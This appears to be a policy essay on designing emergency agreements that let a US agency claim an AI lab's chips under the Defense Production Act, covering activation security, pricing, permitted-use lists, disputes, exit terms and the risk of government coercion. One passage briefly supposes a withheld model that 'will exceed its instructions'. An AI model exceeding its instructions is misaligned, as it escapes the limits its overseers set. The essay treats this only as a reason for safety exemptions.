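Officials need a way to send work to the lab's machines, such as a network link, user accounts and a practiced procedure, and an attacker could use any of these. In 2024 US agencies disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into American phone companies and copied information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. A link left unused for years is particularly risky, because few people would notice odd traffic on it or remember to update its software. A hacker might also forge an activation notice and pose as a government customer to use thousands of chips running a frontier model.

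A site built to keep foreign spies away from the weights is safer for government work than an ordinary data center, and may be safer than a government facility holding a second copy of the weights. The agency can get most of this benefit at modest risk if it sends files to the model and receives answers without ever logging in to the systems that store the weights. The lab can keep the link physically disconnected until activation, confirm the notice by calling an official it already knows, and delete the accounts afterward. These steps might take a few hours. The utilities could probably wait that long, but a missile defense crew could not.

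### When the claim starts and how far it goes

Letting the agency invoke the claim on its own would be fastest, but an official with a long backlog could call the backlog an emergency. If the lab had to consent each time, the government would have little more than it has as an ordinary customer. Requiring a presidential declaration is a reasonable compromise, and H.R. 7688 relies on declarations too, but a national emergency can stay in force for years. The agreement should therefore also require a recent event and a signed statement that describes the work and explains why existing capacity cannot handle it. If the agreement names a Senate-confirmed official who must sign the statement, the lab will know whose notice to obey and Congress will know whom to question.

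With a single level of activation, that official would have to take the whole reserve or nothing. Stages like CRAF's let the official take only part of it in a small emergency. They also slow the response if the agency starts at a low stage and the crisis grows, so the agency should be able to begin at the higher stage if someone authorized to approve it signs.

The agreement can express the share of capacity as a number of chips, a percentage or a rate of requests. A fixed number is easy to audit but becomes outdated as the lab grows. A percentage adjusts with the lab's size, though the lab could reduce the agency's share by relabeling inference chips as training chips. Using the average over the previous three months would make that harder. A rate of requests suits the agency best, but some requests take far more computing than others, so the agreement would still need a ceiling in chips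 to protect customers if the agency kept finding more work.

The claim should have a fixed end date, so that it lapses unless someone acts to extend it. Automatic renewal would defeat the purpose of the end date, so each renewal should require a new statement of the work left to do. A yearly limit on total days of use would stop an agency from running one activation straight after another.

### Price, models and rules of use

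The agency might pay for the lab's promise, for the chip time it uses and for the business the lab loses. An annual fee or the security support itself can cover the promise. For chip time, the parties should agree in peacetime which of the lab's prices counts as comparable, so that the lab can't overcharge during a crisis and the agency can't demand a discount.

Lost business is harder to price because the two sides would dispute the amount. A flat payment for each day of activation would avoid that dispute and discourage officials from treating the chips as free. But the lab should not add this payment to the price of a rated order, because of the DPA's rule on comparable prices. Building the expected loss into the annual fee would be safer.

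A contract that names a particular model will soon be out of date, while one that covers "any model" would include those the lab has not released. It would probably be best to cover the most capable model that the lab sells to any customer on the day of activation. The contract could also set a minimum capability. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), a June 2026 executive order creates a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and deciding which are "covered frontier models". Requiring a model with that status would prevent the lab from supplying a weak one. But a test of cyber capability would not show that a model was reliable enough for work on the power grid.

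The negotiations are most likely to fail over the usage policy. During the dispute with Anthropic, a senior Pentagon official said, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", according to a repost of news coverage, aggregoctt's *Pete Hegseth tells Anthropic to fall in line with DoD desires*. Anthropic said it wanted to support national security in line with what its models could reliably do. A lab could add that a limit it drops in an emergency does little good, because officials will be most tempted to exceed it then.

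The parties could agree in peacetime on a list of emergency uses, such as searching software for flaws or translating intercepted messages. The agency could then use the model for anything on the list without asking the lab, and any other use would need a signed amendment. The lab could not refuse a listed use during an operation, and the agency could not use the emergency to expand what the model may do. A department that insists on "all lawful uses" would reject these terms and have to find another lab.

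A lab also needs an exemption for models it has withheld as unsafe, or it could have to supply a model that it knows will exceed its instructions. But the lab could then call its best model unsafe to keep it from the government. To prevent this, the agreement could exempt a model only if the lab has withheld it from every customer and recorded its reasons before the activation. Government evaluators could see the test results but not overrule the lab.

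### Exercises, disputes and exit

An announced test gives the lab time to prepare, so it is weaker evidence of how the lab would perform in an emergency, but a surprise test could disrupt customers at a bad time. One test a year, on an unannounced date within an agreed month, would be a fair compromise. The annual fee should depend on the lab passing the test, to avoid another failure like the one at the Baltimore vaccine plant. Government testers should also try to break in through the emergency link and to trigger the claim with a forged notice.

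The agreement should set different rules for different kinds of dispute. If the two sides disagree about the number of chips or the price, the lab should supply the chips and argue later, because the government can correct a mistake with money. If they disagree about whether the agreement permits a use, the lab should be able to refuse that job until someone decides, because nobody can undo the use. An ordinary government contract claim goes first to the agency's own contracting officer, who normally has 60 days to answer. A standing arbitrator with a security clearance would be much faster.

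Exit terms have to protect both sides. If either side could end the agreement at once, the lab might take the secure building and quit the day before a crisis, and the agency could threaten to withdraw its support to win an unrelated argument. Requiring a year's notice from either side, with partial repayment if the lab leaves early, would reduce both risks. The lab should not be able to leave during an activation unless the agency has broken the agreement.

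### A sample clause and a 45-day crisis

Here is a short version with invented numbers:

1. The Secretary of Energy may activate Stage 1 by signed notice if an event in the past 30 days threatens the power grid. The notice names the event, the work and the end date. Stage 2 also requires the President's signature.
2. The Lab supplies up to 5% of its US inference chips at Stage 1, starting the day after the notice, and up to 20% at Stage 2, starting two days after the notice.
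3. Stage 1 lasts up to 14 days and Stage 2 up to 20. The President may renew Stage 2 once a year, for up to 10 days, after reporting to Congress on the remaining work.
4. The Lab supplies the most capable model that it sells to any customer, for the uses in Schedule A. Models that it has withheld from every customer for recorded safety reasons are exempt.
5. The Department pays $10 per chip-hour, the Lab's regular price for short-notice capacity.
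6. An arbitrator decides disputes within 48 hours. Meanwhile the Lab supplies the chips but may refuse a disputed use.
7. The Lab passes one exercise a year at the Stage 1 level.
8. The Department pays $200 million toward the Lab's secure site. If the Lab leaves within five years, it repays one-fifth for each year remaining. It may leave without repaying if the Department takes more than this clause allows.

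Suppose the lab has 40,000 inference chips, as in the earlier example, and none are idle. A military DO order uses 5,000, and unrated customers use 35,000. Searching the utilities' software takes 8,000 chips for three weeks, or 168,000 chip-days.

The department discovers the attack on day 1, and the Secretary activates Stage 1. On day 8 the hackers cut off power to a city, and the President approves Stage 2, which begins on day 10. The search finishes at the end of day 28. After that, the department needs only 3,000 chips to check the utilities' repairs, so it releases the rest.

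| Days | Basis for the claim | Chips for the department | Chip-days | Chips left for unrated customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab prepares | 0 | 0 | 35,000 |
| 2–9 | Stage 1 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 33,000 |
| 10–28 | Stage 2 | 8,000 | 152,000 | 27,000 |
| 29–39 | Stage 2, then renewal | 3,000 | 33,000 | 32,000 |
| 40–45 | None | What it can buy | Unknown | Up to 35,000 |

The department uses 201,000 chip-days, or about 4.8 million chip-hours, and pays $48.2 million. Unrated customers lose about 23% of their capacity at the worst point. On day 15 officials ask the model to break into the hackers' own servers. Schedule A covers finding flaws in the utilities' software but not attacking anyone, so the lab refuses that job and continues the search. The arbitrator rules for the lab on day 17.

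Starting at Stage 1 delayed the department. If the President had signed on day 1, the search would have finished on day 23, five days sooner. An official who expected the attack to spread should have asked for Stage 2 immediately.

Because its end date is fixed, the claim also ends six days before the crisis does. The department must then compete with other buyers for 3,000 chips' worth of service, possibly while the utilities are still finding faulty repairs. The drafters could reduce this problem by letting the department keep a small number of chips for another two weeks.

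If the DPA is in force, the department might instead seek a rated order for the last six days, and the clause probably could not prevent it. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), several Supreme Court justices relied on the rule that a contract does not surrender the government's sovereign powers unless it does so unmistakably. An Energy Department contract could also hardly bind the President. The last sentence of the clause discourages such an order by letting the lab leave the agreement without repaying. The drafters should make clear that "takes" includes taking chips by rated order, because the department would otherwise argue that the clause does not cover such orders.

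### Choosing the legal form

An ordinary reserve contract remains in force if the DPA lapses. But if the lab displaces customers only because it promised to in that contract, section 707 probably does not protect it from their lawsuits. The lab would have to write an exception for government emergencies into its customer contracts.

The agency could also sign a standing agreement in peacetime and place a rated order under it on activation. The rating would protect the lab much better, because its failure to serve other customers would result from an order under the Act. However, Title I would have to be in force on the day of activation, leaving aside the disputed argument about rated contracts that agencies signed before a lapse. With the December expiry date approaching, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that another stopgap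 funding bill appeared inevitable and that the White House had suggested one running through 31 March. Such a bill would keep Title I in force only if it also extended the Act.

The safest arrangement combines the two forms. The lab promises capacity by contract, and the agency adds a rating on activation if it can. Without a rating, the lab supplies only what its customer contracts let it divert.

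If several labs need to coordinate, for example to decide which of them will serve utilities and which will serve hospitals, they can use a voluntary agreement under section 708. Without its legal protection, competitors who discuss capacity and customers could violate antitrust law. A single lab that makes its own agreement with an agency doesn't have this problem.

Defense officials like this tool. In *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, Roque (2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, as saying that it lets munitions suppliers work together and "essentially collude". President Trump authorized such agreements for munitions in June 2026. His administration has also used section 708 for nuclear fuel, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*.

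*Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (eCFR, 2025) sets out the Energy Department's process for nuclear companies. The President must find conditions that may directly threaten the national defense or its preparedness programs. Each drafting meeting requires at least seven days' notice, the attendance of antitrust officials, and a verbatim transcript. The public can attend unless the department closes the meeting for a legal reason such as secrecy. The Attorney General must then find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. These rules do not cover AI labs, so the department would need new ones.

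Section 708 gives participants a defense against antitrust claims if they act within the approved agreement. They must prove they qualify, and the government must have "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement, according to the text published by the U.S. House. The defense fails if a participant acted to violate antitrust law. No court has published a decision on how far the defense extends, so labs should avoid discussing prices unless the agreement clearly requires it. Section 708 also gives participants a defense against breach-of-contract claims if action under the agreement during an emergency was the predominant cause of the breach. This could protect a lab from displaced customers' claims when section 707 does not.

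Because section 708 is permanent, the labs could keep coordinating during a lapse, but the government could not make them stay in the agreement. Under the Energy Department's rules, a company can leave by written notice, and the antitrust defense does not cover anything done after an agreement ends. The procedure is also too slow to begin in an emergency, so the labs would have to finish the agreement before one starts. Russell reported that FEMA's agreement on medical supplies came too late to have a meaningful effect on the COVID-19 response, partly because of mandatory waiting periods.

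### Conditions attached to public benefits

The government cannot demand whatever it wants in return for security support, even though a lab can refuse the support. A promise to supply the government with chips first is probably lawful. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied federal money to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access, reasoning that Congress could have required access directly. The same reasoning probably supports a priority promise, because Title I already lets the government compel much of what the promise would cover.

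Conditions on a lab's speech are more doubtful. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use that money to control the recipient's speech outside the program. An agency could therefore set rules for its own work at the secure site, but it could not easily require the lab to stop criticizing the Pentagon. A demand that the lab drop its usage policy for every customer could face the same objection.

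The Constitution also limits demands for property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government could not require raisin growers to hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. A lab that declines a grant can carry on as before, so *Horne* probably does not apply to security support. It would matter more if the government demanded chips in return for permission to sell a model.

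### Dependence, threats and control over a lab's rules

The size of the government's contribution is a poor measure of a lab's dependence on it. A lab could replace a $200 million grant by raising money from investors, but it would have much more trouble replacing counterintelligence officers who know which foreign services are targeting its staff, even if they cost the government only $5 million a year. The June memorandum says it creates no enforceable rights, so a lab that gets such help under it could not sue to keep it.

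Political favor might also influence who gets money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that DPA money was going to Republican-backed energy projects, most recently a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Officials might not treat AI labs the same way, but a lab that expected them to might avoid publicly criticizing the administration, even if no one asked it to.

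Threats can work in the same way. If an official hints at a rated order or a loss of security support and the lab gives in, there is no order for a court to review. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) bars officials from using coercion to suppress speech, but a lab would have to prove what the official said and be willing to sue the government that protects it. Other companies also notice such threats. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show many of them what the government was willing to do to force changes in their products. The American Security Project, which supports more government help with AI security, criticized the Pentagon for using its legal powers as coercion.

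The law firm Jones Walker objected that the government tried to change Anthropic's safeguards through a 72-hour ultimatum instead of a rule open to public comment or an act of Congress. A security agreement could also change a lab's safeguards without either process, and with less public attention. If the agreement comes up for renewal every year, an official can ask for one more permitted use each time, and the lab may find each request too small to risk losing its guards by refusing. A five-year term, with changes to the list of permitted uses only by mutual consent, would make this harder.

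### Safeguards and the critics' objections

Critics of the DPA, including Grabow, mostly object to its breadth. The R Street Institute says the Act's vague definition of national defense lets presidents invoke it almost without limit. Recent events support this criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have used the Act for energy supply chains, and that the Pentagon's latest funding request is nearly 100 times what Congress appropriated the year before. The federation welcomes some of this, particularly support for power-grid equipment.

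*Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, a critique from the National Taxpayers Union, suggests a narrower list of uses, congressional approval for new interpretations, and time limits. A reserve contract can include its own list of uses and time limits without Congress amending the Act. A fixed end date is the most dependable safeguard because it works even if no judge or committee acts. Defense officials would probably also resist it the most, since they cannot know how long a war will last.

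Court review would be a weaker check than it seems, because judges tend to defer to the President on what national defense requires, and a lawsuit might outlast a 45-day crisis. Judges can more readily decide whether the agency took 9,000 chips when the limit was 8,000, or used the model for something not on the list, so the agreement should state its limits in terms that a court can check.

Reports to Congress can't stop an activation, but they could expose a pattern of pressure. To do that, they would have to include informal requests for priority, any warning that support might end, and how much service other customers lost. Much of this is commercially sensitive, so some of it would have to go to the committees in confidence.

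These safeguards would not fully satisfy Grabow or the taxpayers' group, because the executive could still extend the DPA to a new industry without a vote in Congress. An ordinary contract with no rating would largely avoid that objection but give the lab weaker legal protection. The safeguards also would not remove the threat that Huddleston describes. The most useful term against that threat is a year of continued security help after any dispute, so that the lab has time to replace what it can.
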